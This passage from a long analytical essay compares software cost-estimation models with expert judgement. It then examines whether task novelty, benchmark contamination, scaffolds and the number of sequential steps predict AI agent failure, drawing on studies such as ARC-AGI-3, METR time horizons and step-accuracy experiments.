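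Some information won't fit into any list of cost drivers. Jørgensen's example was a serious conflict between a project's leader and its best programmer. An expert who knew about the conflict could allow for it, but no model he knew of included it. Boehm pointed out that COCOMO's ratings of analysts and programmers cover how well a team communicates and cooperates. But someone has to notice the conflict and lower the rating, so the model still depends on an expert's judgement.

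Boehm saw resistance to pressure as one of the main advantages of models. If a customer or manager wants a lower figure, the estimator has to change the size or a rating in the model, and everyone can see the change. Jørgensen called the objectivity of models a myth, since people choose the inputs and can bias them under pressure. He had repeatedly seen projects that officially used a model but adjusted it until it gave the figure their experts already had in mind. Boehm's point still partly holds, because people can challenge a suspicious rating more easily than a hunch.

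Boehm also valued models for answering "what if" questions, such as how costs would change with a more experienced team, because estimators can quickly run hundreds of cases through a formula. He had surveyed 16 managers who buy software and 28 professional cost estimators, and asked them to rate the value of models compared with judgement from 1 to 5, where 3 meant equal. Both groups rated models highest for preparing cost proposals, at 4.3 and 4.4. For deciding whether to build software or buy it, the ratings were only 2.35 and 2.7. The survey measured opinions, and Jørgensen said he had seen no evidence that "what if" estimates from models were accurate.

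Boehm eventually stopped expecting either method to become very accurate, because software development changes too fast. He advised developers to rank a program's features and build it in stages, so they could drop the least important ones if the work ran late.

### COCOMO against newer methods

Jørgensen believed that more advanced models would bring little improvement. Menzies, Boehm and their colleagues recommend using COCOMO, but their results support him on this point. They tested COCOMO II, with the constants published in 2000, against newer methods on four sets of projects. Each method estimated one project at a time and could learn from all the other projects in the same set.

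The table shows the median error of several methods as a percentage of the error from guessing. The tuned version of COCOMO II has constants fitted to the other projects in the set. A regression tree splits past projects into groups with similar effort. The "nearest project" method uses the effort of the most similar past project as its estimate.

| Projects | COCOMO II | Tuned COCOMO II | Regression tree | Nearest project | Linear regression |
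|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 from NASA, up to 2010 | 34% | 41% | 46% | 49% | 90% |
| 93 in COCOMO format, up to 2005 | 13% | 22% | 14% | 22% | 94% |
| 92 from NASA, up to 1993 | 15% | 13% | 34% | 33% | 53% |
| 63 from Boehm's 1981 book | 3% | 4% | 13% | 30% | 75% |

No method, including two newer ones that discard unhelpful past projects before estimating, ranked significantly above both versions of COCOMO II on any of the four sets. The 1981 projects were an easier test for COCOMO II because its developers had used them to build it, but the other three sets had no overlap with its development data.

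Linear regression did badly, probably because it had to learn a weight for each of more than 20 features from a few dozen projects. With so little data, regression tends to fit chance patterns. COCOMO II's developers had already worked out its weights from a larger set of projects. The cost drivers also improved the estimates on three of the four sets, where COCOMO II did significantly better than methods that used only lines of code. On the 17 recent NASA projects, the difference was too small to be sure of.

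These results are hard to reconcile with Kemerer's, where COCOMO was nearly five times worse than guessing. The difference may partly be because all four data sets recorded projects in COCOMO's own format. Someone had rated every driver and counted the lines of code with the model in mind. Menzies and colleagues conclude that what is recorded about a project may matter more than how it is analysed. Their results don't cover companies that keep other kinds of records.

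Tuning to local data helped less than Kemerer's test suggested it would. The tuned version was about as good as the standard one on three data sets and significantly worse on the fourth. When tuning seemed worthwhile, it needed little data. Menzies and colleagues also tried a simplified COCOMO II that rated each driver only as below nominal, nominal or above nominal and was tuned on eight projects. Its error was three to six percentage points higher than the standard model's.

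### Errors in early size estimates

All these tests gave the models the program's final size. Mathew, Menzies and Hihn (2016), in *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation*, studied the effect of using an estimated size instead. They first checked how wrong early size estimates tend to be. In 50 US Department of Defense projects, every early estimate was within 100% of the final size, as were all but one of the estimates that 14 NASA projects made just before coding. One NASA program ended up 236% larger than its first estimate.

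They then multiplied the size of each program in the same four sets of projects by a random number. At the highest setting, this number ranged from 0 to 2, so the size could be wrong by up to 100% in either direction. They repeated this 100 times and compared COCOMO II's median error, again relative to guessing, with its error when it had the true size.

| Projects | True size | Size wrong by up to 100% |
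|---|---|---|
| NASA, up to 2010 | 43% | 68% |
| COCOMO format, up to 2005 | 13% | 26% |
| NASA, up to 1993 | 14% | 27% |
| Boehm's 1981 book | 3% | 8% |

Errors rose by 5 to 25 percentage points, and on three of the four sets they roughly doubled or more. Mathew and colleagues nevertheless call the increase surprisingly small. They also say it was not statistically significant, but in their own rankings the largest size errors fall in a significantly worse group on all four sets.

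With nominal ratings, COCOMO II multiplies its estimate by 2.14 when the size doubles, so an error in size causes a nearly proportional error in the estimate. The effect of size errors looks modest mainly where the model was already inaccurate for other reasons, as on the recent NASA projects. Mathew and colleagues are right that these other reasons matter a great deal. For a program of a given size, the most and least favourable combinations of COCOMO II's multipliers give estimates about 2,000 times apart.

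The simulation was also a milder test than "up to 100%" suggests, because a random multiplier between 0 and 2 is wrong by only 50% on average and is too high as often as too low. Real early estimates may be too low more often than too high, because customers tend to add features later. The results still suggest that a rough size is usable, and COCOMO II remained more accurate than guessing on all four sets after the random changes.

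### Overruns and overconfident ranges

Jørgensen cites a review of surveys which found that real projects take on average 30% to 40% more effort than estimated. He saw no substantial improvement over the years. These errors are far smaller than those in some laboratory tests, which reached several hundred per cent. Estimators in real companies can talk to the customer and the team, and adjust the work as it proceeds.

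Competition for contracts makes overruns worse. Suppose five companies bid for a job, and their estimates are right on average but vary by chance. The customer tends to choose a low bid, which is more likely to be an underestimate. The winner may then overrun even though the companies as a group were not optimistic.

Estimators also underestimate their uncertainty. When software professionals gave ranges they were 90% sure would contain the actual effort, only 60% to 70% of the ranges did. A manager who budgeted from these ranges would run short three or four times as often as planned.

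Managers and analysts tend to blame inaccurate estimates on users. Arnuphaptrairong reports a survey by Lederer and Prasad in which 116 of them rated 24 possible causes. They rated frequent requests for changes highest, followed by users' poor understanding of their own requirements. But actual inaccuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.45, with performance reviews that ignored whether people had met their estimates. Failure to compare estimates with results during the project came third, at 0.33. These correlations fit Boehm's complaint that companies throw away their old estimates once a project overruns, but they don't prove that better reviews would improve estimates.

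The accuracy of people's past estimates helps predict the accuracy of their future ones. Jørgensen describes a study of 20 professionals with similar backgrounds, in which the correlation between accuracy on past and future programming tasks was 0.40. Using past errors to predict which of two people would be more overoptimistic on future tasks gave the right answer 68% of the time.

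## Whether novelty predicts failure

COCOMO II's precedentedness rating describes how familiar a project is to the organisation that will build it. The equivalent for an AI agent would be how familiar a task is to the model, but evaluators can rarely inspect what a model learned in training, so they often use something easier to observe, such as whether anyone has solved the problem before. A task can be novel by that measure and still be familiar to the model, or the reverse.

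### Four senses of novelty

A task is new to the world if nobody has done it before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open since the 1970s. But many easy tasks are new to the world too. For example, nobody has sorted a newly generated list of 50 random numbers, but any current agent can sort it.

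A task may instead be absent from the model's training data. Slay the Spire 2, a card game, came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended, but the model beat one of its randomly generated daily challenges. The game is a sequel, so the training data probably contained plenty of useful material about the first game.

A task can look new to a model that has trained on an equivalent one. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a function in a model's training data that does the same job with different names and a different method. The two share little wording, but a model that has learned one can solve the other.

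Finally, a task may be new to the person who rates it but not to the agent. Someone who has never worked on the web framework Django would probably call any bug in it novel. But OpenAI has used one Django task, `django-11451`, as an example of a benchmark problem that models already knew from training. Agents solved it in 72% of attempts. Krsteski and Meyer predicted that it would be about as hard as the average task in its benchmark, but it was about half a standard deviation easier. They read the gap as a sign of familiarity. However, their predictor leaves most differences in difficulty between tasks unexplained, so gaps of this size must be common among unfamiliar tasks too.

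### Ways to measure novelty in advance

The measure that is easiest to compute compares the date of a task with the date on which the model's training data ends. The result depends on the agent, as it should. A bug from June 2025 is new to a model whose data ends in January 2025 but may be old to one whose data ends in December 2025. However, the date only shows whether the model could have seen this exact task. Slay the Spire 2 counts as novel by this measure even if the training data covers the first game. An older task may be missing from the data, and an agent with a web browser can look up things newer than its training.

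Text overlap is a more direct measure of novelty. Developers search their training data for benchmark text to remove it, and an evaluator could use the same search. GPT-3's developers looked for 13 matching words in a row, and GPT-4's for 50 matching characters. Spiesberger and colleagues tried these methods on pairs of texts they had already confirmed were duplicates in content. The 50-character search found 6.5% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and 0.3% for MBPP. All the methods combined found 10.9% and 0.6%. An evaluator who relied on text overlap would therefore label most of these familiar problems as novel.

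Comparing meanings works better. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text is about, so texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to find the closest training texts for each benchmark problem, then asked a language model whether each pair posed the same problem. They needed the second step because texts with close embeddings often shared only a subject. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is identical, only 60% to 85% were duplicates. The method also requires access to the training data. The developers of Olmo 3, the model studied, publish theirs, but the companies behind the leading models keep theirs secret.

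A person or a language model can rate a task's novelty without access to the training data. A person's rating may mostly reflect that person's own experience. A model's rating is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but a model can't simply list what it trained on. Sometimes a model's reasoning accidentally reveals that a task is familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Gemini 3 solved a puzzle from an older ARC benchmark, in which numbers stand for colours. The prompt named neither the benchmark nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the benchmark does. Such a clue appears only after the model has started the task, so it can't be used to predict failure in advance.

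### Token entropy

A model's uncertainty about a text can also serve as a measure of novelty. At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads these probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v. With only two possible tokens and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 if each token has a probability of 50%, 0.47 if the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.08 if they are 99% and 1%. A model that has learned from many similar texts can often guess the next token, so low entropy may be a sign of familiarity.

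Krsteski and Meyer applied this to reasoning about the task. They gave each task's description to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. They then ran a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on the description and reasoning, and calculated its entropy at each token of the reasoning from the 100 most likely next tokens. They summarised each task's entropies in a few numbers, such as the average and the spread, and fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from them.

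The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty. A benchmark is "known" if the formula was trained on other tasks from it, and "unseen" if the formula was trained only on other benchmarks.

| Feature | Known benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task's text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy of the reasoning | 0.193 | 0.137 |

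Entropy was the best of the three measures, but none predicts difficulty accurately. If difficulties and predictions both follow a bell curve, a measure with a rank correlation of 0.193 picks the harder of two tasks about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On unseen benchmarks, entropy picks the harder task in about 55% of pairs and text length in 53%.

Entropy also reflects things other than novelty. Text can be hard to predict because there are many sensible ways to phrase it. A small model may also predict poorly on a topic that a frontier agent handles well. And entropy tends to fall as a text goes on, because the model has more context, so a strange condition near the end of a problem can have lower entropy than the ordinary words at the start. Krsteski and Meyer got better predictions on known benchmarks when they added measures of how entropy changed over the text. Measuring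 entropy with several models also helped on known benchmarks, but not consistently on unseen ones. They suggest that the models may all be sensitive to the wording of each benchmark's tasks.

### Training on near-duplicates

If novelty causes failure, a model should fail less on a task once training has made it familiar. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They split each of three benchmarks in half and trained the model on one half, using either exact copies of the problems or rewritten versions. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked answers. They then tested the model on the original problems from both halves.

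The benchmarks were MuSR (reasoning problems set in stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on the half that the training covered, then on the other half. Ranges cover several ways of rewriting the problems.

| Benchmark | Before training | After exact copies | After rewritten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66% | 88% / 87% | 86–88% / 86–88% |
| ZebraLogic | 37% | 48% / 43% | 28–39% / 28–37% |
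| MBPP | 46% | 63% / 49% | 55% / 54% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on problems included in the training and on those left out, so familiarity with this kind of problem helped, with no added benefit from having seen the particular problem. An evaluator who checked only whether a given task was in the training data would have missed this effect. On MBPP, by contrast, exact copies mainly helped with the copied exercises. On ZebraLogic, rewritten puzzles didn't help, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. ZebraLogic is a poor test of novelty anyway, because about half of its puzzles were already in Olmo 3's original training data word for word.

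When Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model on texts with similar embeddings that were not duplicates, accuracy on MuSR and MBPP barely changed, so a shared subject was not enough to produce these gains. The gains also mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. Accuracy stayed at 28% to 30% on TrueDetective, which they paired with MuSR, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it from the start. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises did raise accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, from 55% to 67%.

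They also tried a more realistic amount of duplication. From their search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given MBPP exercise. They applied this rate to half of MuSR, mixing four rewritten versions of each of 125 problems into a set of 10,000 examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 problems than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model without duplicates getting worse during training, from 57% halfway through to 51% at the end.

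These models answered questions and did not act as agents, so the results only indirectly support a claim about long agent tasks. Claude's worked answers may also have caused some of the improvement by teaching Olmo 3 a better way to reason about such problems, since better teachers produced larger gains.

Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data, so if agents fail more often on novel problems, it may be partly because those problems tend to be harder for everyone. A fair comparison would use novel and familiar tasks that take skilled people equally long.

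### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI reasoning contests, built the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 around novelty. It has 135 turn-based puzzle games, 110 of them private. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The prompt includes an instruction to win, but not the rules or the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and the games require only basic ideas such as symmetry, gravity and the persistence of objects. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people could finish without having seen them before.

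To test whether two games were too alike, the designers also asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if two games each need a 200-line solution and a single 180-line program solves both, the games share most of their logic and probably aren't distinct enough. The test defines novelty precisely, but it requires the solutions, and it compares the games with each other rather than with a model's training data.

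The benchmark's score depends on efficiency. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a typical successful person gets 25% for a level, because the formula squares the ratio of human to agent actions. ARC Prize stops an agent that takes five times as many actions as the person, so a completed level earns at least about 4%, and later levels count for more. A total below 1% therefore means the agent rarely got past the first level or two.

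All four frontier models that ARC Prize tested when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026 scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later gave scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize on the November results in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

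| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

This is strong evidence against novelty as a stable predictor. A formula fitted in March would have predicted almost certain failure on unfamiliar games without instructions. By September, that prediction would have been wrong for nearly every game in the adapted set-up. Novelty might still help to rank tasks at a given time, but its weight would need refitting for each generation of agents.

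Part of the change came from the scaffold. OpenAI found that the standard scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping its reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the easier public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-6 Astra gained as much from similar changes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted scaffold and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum effort on the standard scaffold.

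Forgetting probably does more harm when a task is novel. An agent that loses its notes during a chess game still has the rules it learned in training, but in an ARC-AGI-3 game it has only what it has worked out since the game began. Some failures that look like an inability to handle novelty may therefore be memory failures, which an evaluator could predict from the scaffold.

A scaffold can also give an agent a strategy. The benchmark's designers hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the other public games. The same scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked from.

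Training may also have made the games less novel. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a new one is likely to resemble something in the training data. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 believe this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI said that an early version of its o3 model had trained on 75% of the first one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Competitors design their systems for the puzzle format, so the format is familiar to those systems even when the individual puzzles are new. To limit this effect, the designers of ARC-AGI-3 made the private games differ from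 the public ones, but outsiders can't check what GPT-6 Astra trained on.

GPT-6 Astra's play suggests that it was learning during the games. ARC Prize found that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, called the system impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and that he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

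### New results in mathematics

Research mathematics tests novelty differently, because the answer to an open problem cannot be in the training data. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture when it scored 7.8% on games that people usually finish within minutes. It could solve a problem that no one had solved before, but an unfamiliar form, combined with a scaffold that did not retain earlier information, made simple games nearly impossible for it.

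OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. AI therefore doesn't always fail at problems that are new to the world, but it may still fail at them more often than at other problems. Mathematicians may have guided the model, so these results don't necessarily come from an agent working alone. People also hear far more about the problems AI solves than about the ones it tries and doesn't solve, so we can't calculate a pass rate from a list of discoveries.

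A sceptic can also reply that a new theorem may need no unfamiliar ideas. It could come from combining known methods in a new order and strictly checking the result. *ARC-AGI-3* argues more generally that current models can automate a field if their training covers the necessary knowledge and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics has a vast literature, and proof checkers provide the feedback.

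Checking makes a low success rate useful. Suppose each of an agent's attempts at a proof has an independent 1% chance of being valid. In 500 attempts, the agent has a 99% chance of finding at least one valid proof, which the checker will identify. Without a checker, someone would have to choose among 500 plausible proofs, nearly all of them wrong. An agent could therefore do well on new theorems but badly on an equally new business plan, which has no such checker.

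Alternatively, the best models may now be able to come up with the new ideas a problem requires. Existing results don't settle which account is right, but some experiments could. Researchers could choose a list of open problems in advance, have experts rate how far each seems from known methods, and publish every attempt. If AI mostly recombines known methods, its pass rate should fall sharply as that distance grows, even when a checker is available. Researchers could also give agents equally unfamiliar tasks with and without exact feedback, keeping the scaffold and number of attempts the same. If agents fail mainly without that feedback, evaluators would learn more from whether an agent can check its own work than from how new the task is.

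The proofs are also evidence. Mathematicians could list the main ideas in the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture and search the earlier literature for each one. Finding them all would support the recombination account. It would not show that a similar method must fail on the next problem, since human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known parts.

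## Decomposition depth and the number of steps

An agent can fail a familiar task because the task has many steps. A model that adds two small numbers correctly almost every time may get the running total wrong after a few dozen additions.

Decomposition depth counts only subtasks that must be done in sequence, so it differs from the total amount of work. Translating 100 unrelated sentences has a depth of 1 because no translation depends on another. Following 100 clues, each of which gives the location of the next, has a depth of 100.

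Depth also differs from nesting, which is the number of levels of subtasks within subtasks. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard method for 10 disks has 10 levels of nesting but takes 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves, each of which starts from the position the previous one left. A task with few subtasks can still be very hard if one subtask is very hard, such as finding the key idea of a proof.

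Depth also differs from the number of steps an agent takes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80.

The same task can have several depths, depending on who divides it up. A manager might split a bug fix into four subtasks (reproduce the bug, find the cause, repair it, test the repair), while the agent's log contains 40 commands. Someone who solves the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi by hand makes 1,023 moves, but a programmer can write a short function that prints them all. All of these counts are valid, but a predictor trained on one way of counting would give bad forecasts with another.

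### When every step must succeed

Suppose a task has n steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The chance that the first two succeed is p × p, and the chance that all n succeed is

P(success) = p^n

Taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p at 99% and s at 50%, n is 69.

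| Success per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) stresses an optimistic consequence of this formula. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look like a tiny gain on a benchmark of short tasks, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long.

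The same sensitivity makes forecasting hard. On a task of 100 steps, the formula gives 13% success if step accuracy is 98%, 37% if it is 99%, and 61% if it is 99.5%. An evaluator who counted the steps correctly but overestimated step accuracy by one percentage point could predict 37% success when the correct figure was 13%.

The result does not depend on how finely the task is divided, as long as p is adjusted to match. Grouping the 100 steps into 50 pairs lowers p from 99% to 98.01%, and the result is still 37%. A step count is therefore of little use without a success rate for steps of that size. The formula also ignores order, giving 37% for both 100 unrelated sentences and 100 linked clues, so it accounts for how many steps must succeed but not for depth in the strict sense.

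### A half-life for agents

Steps are hard to count on real tasks, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes of human time instead. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then halves over a fixed length of time, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

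Here t is the human completion time and h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

The data came from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran each agent about eight times on each of 170 tasks and fitted a curve of success against human completion time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve passes 50%. Ord drew his own curves, which have one adjustable number instead of two, over the results of six agents. Judging by eye, he found that they fitted about as well as METR's overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He said that someone should test the fit formally.

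A constant failure rate implies that every agent's 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, that would be 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons, which means that success fell more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate predicts.

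Human results were further from the prediction. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so with a constant failure rate they would succeed on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long. They succeeded on more than 20%. Ord gives the predicted figure as 6.25%, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.

### Why the failure rate seems to fall

Differences between tasks could explain the gap. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest. On 30-minute tasks, it succeeds on 12.5% of the hard ones and 92% of the easy ones, or 52% overall. A single constant failure rate that matched this 52% would predict 27% success on one-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 43% because it can still do most of the easy ones. Its 80% horizon is 7 minutes, one fifth of its 50% horizon of 34 minutes, even though its failure rate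 never changes within a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

Or the failure rate may really fall during a task. An agent that has understood the problem and got its tools working may have less left to get wrong. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, allows for this:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1.

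Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) abandoned the constant hazard rate after a new analysis fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter k, which is below 1 when the hazard rate declines, was estimated at around 0.6 for agents, significantly below 1 for every model, and 0.37 for people. METR's own curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two nearly agree for tasks of medium length but differ greatly at the extremes, and the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long as METR's. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

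Such curves also cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or even rising ones.

Repeated runs provide a better test. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a similar two-hour task. The share of one-hour tasks on which it succeeds in both of two runs should therefore equal its success rate on two-hour tasks. If its success rate on two-hour tasks is higher than that, the failure rate falls during a task, and if it is lower, the failure rate rises.

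Zhao applied a version of this test to two releases of METR's data and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. In the older release, the results for all five leading models were evidence against a constant or falling rate. In the newer one, the same was true of nine of the ten leading models on the full set of tasks, but of none when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the failure rate will seem to rise even if it doesn't. Running agents on the same task at several lengths would avoid this problem.

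### Experiments with steps of equal difficulty

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and every step was equally difficult. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having got every step right.

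Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so a long record itself lowers accuracy somewhat. Errors in the record lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. Very large models lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct record, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

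Another test measured how many steps models could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that answered without reasoning couldn't get past about six. Under the p^n formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. The task was to add numbers, which can be done in any order, so the test measures length more than depth.

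*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* was partly a response to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which found that reasoning models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks, or 127 to 255 moves, although they had room to write out far longer solutions. With 10 disks, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves, which *The Illusion of Thinking* took as further evidence that the models failed because of their reasoning and not for lack of space. But careless errors made at a constant rate would also show up early. If a model has a 2% chance of error on each move, half its attempts will have gone wrong by move 35, however long the puzzle is.

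*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi, while some puzzles with fewer moves require a search. In its preliminary test, Claude Opus 4, o3 and other models had very high accuracy when writing a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They used under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that some of the original study's puzzles were impossible to solve.

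The reply is convincing about what the models can do, but an agent that has to make the moves itself still faces a long chain of them. Depth therefore depends on the agent's tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), models got worse at finding the next step as problems got deeper, but reasoning models that could run code showed almost no decline. The type of step also matters. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine puzzles at increasing sizes, and models coped with larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi than of puzzles with many interlocking constraints, such as graph colouring.

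### Sudden drops in accuracy

The p^n formula predicts a smooth decline from the first step, but accuracy sometimes stays high for a while and then drops sharply. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, used about 200,000 prompts to test three models on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi. The p^n formula fitted poorly. They suggest that small inaccuracies in how a model weighs earlier text build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong answer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for how fast the inaccuracies build up and q for the number of ways the answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

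accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares the two formulas when both give 63% at 100 steps.

| Steps | p^n | Threshold formula with q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

If the threshold formula is right, short tests can be very misleading. An evaluator who saw a 98% success rate at 50 steps and applied p^n would expect 93% at 200 steps, but the true figure was 22%. The threshold formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one.

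*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) gives mixed support for p^n. Across nine older models and four types of task, p^n fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations. But when Qwen2.5-72B followed chains of links, it succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with 16, where p^n gives 76% based on the eight-link result. The paper's forecasts for well-known benchmarks are not reliable, because they put success on eight-step tasks at 42% when each step succeeds 61% of the time, and 0.61^8 is about 2%.

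Parts of a single step can also fail at different rates. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the small model Qwen3-8B keep a ledger in 20 runs of 400 steps each. The model had to raise a counter by one at each step, and it made no mistakes in all 8,000 steps. Errors in copying codes and adding pairs of numbers stayed at roughly 0.4% per step. But errors in recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The later repeats were of records from much further back, and the model also began to mistake new records for old ones.

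Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a task in which every step depends on earlier ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b computed MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls, copying four large numbers from call to call. One wrong digit ruins the result. At 99% accuracy per call, p^n gives a 14% chance of success. With one provider, the model was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, which implies 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, although some were development runs that Pai and Xian had stopped.

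The errors weren't independent, since seven runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation. Success also depended heavily on whether the provider's software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn. Without that reasoning, the same model usually failed within the first 24 calls.

### Longer tasks with recent models

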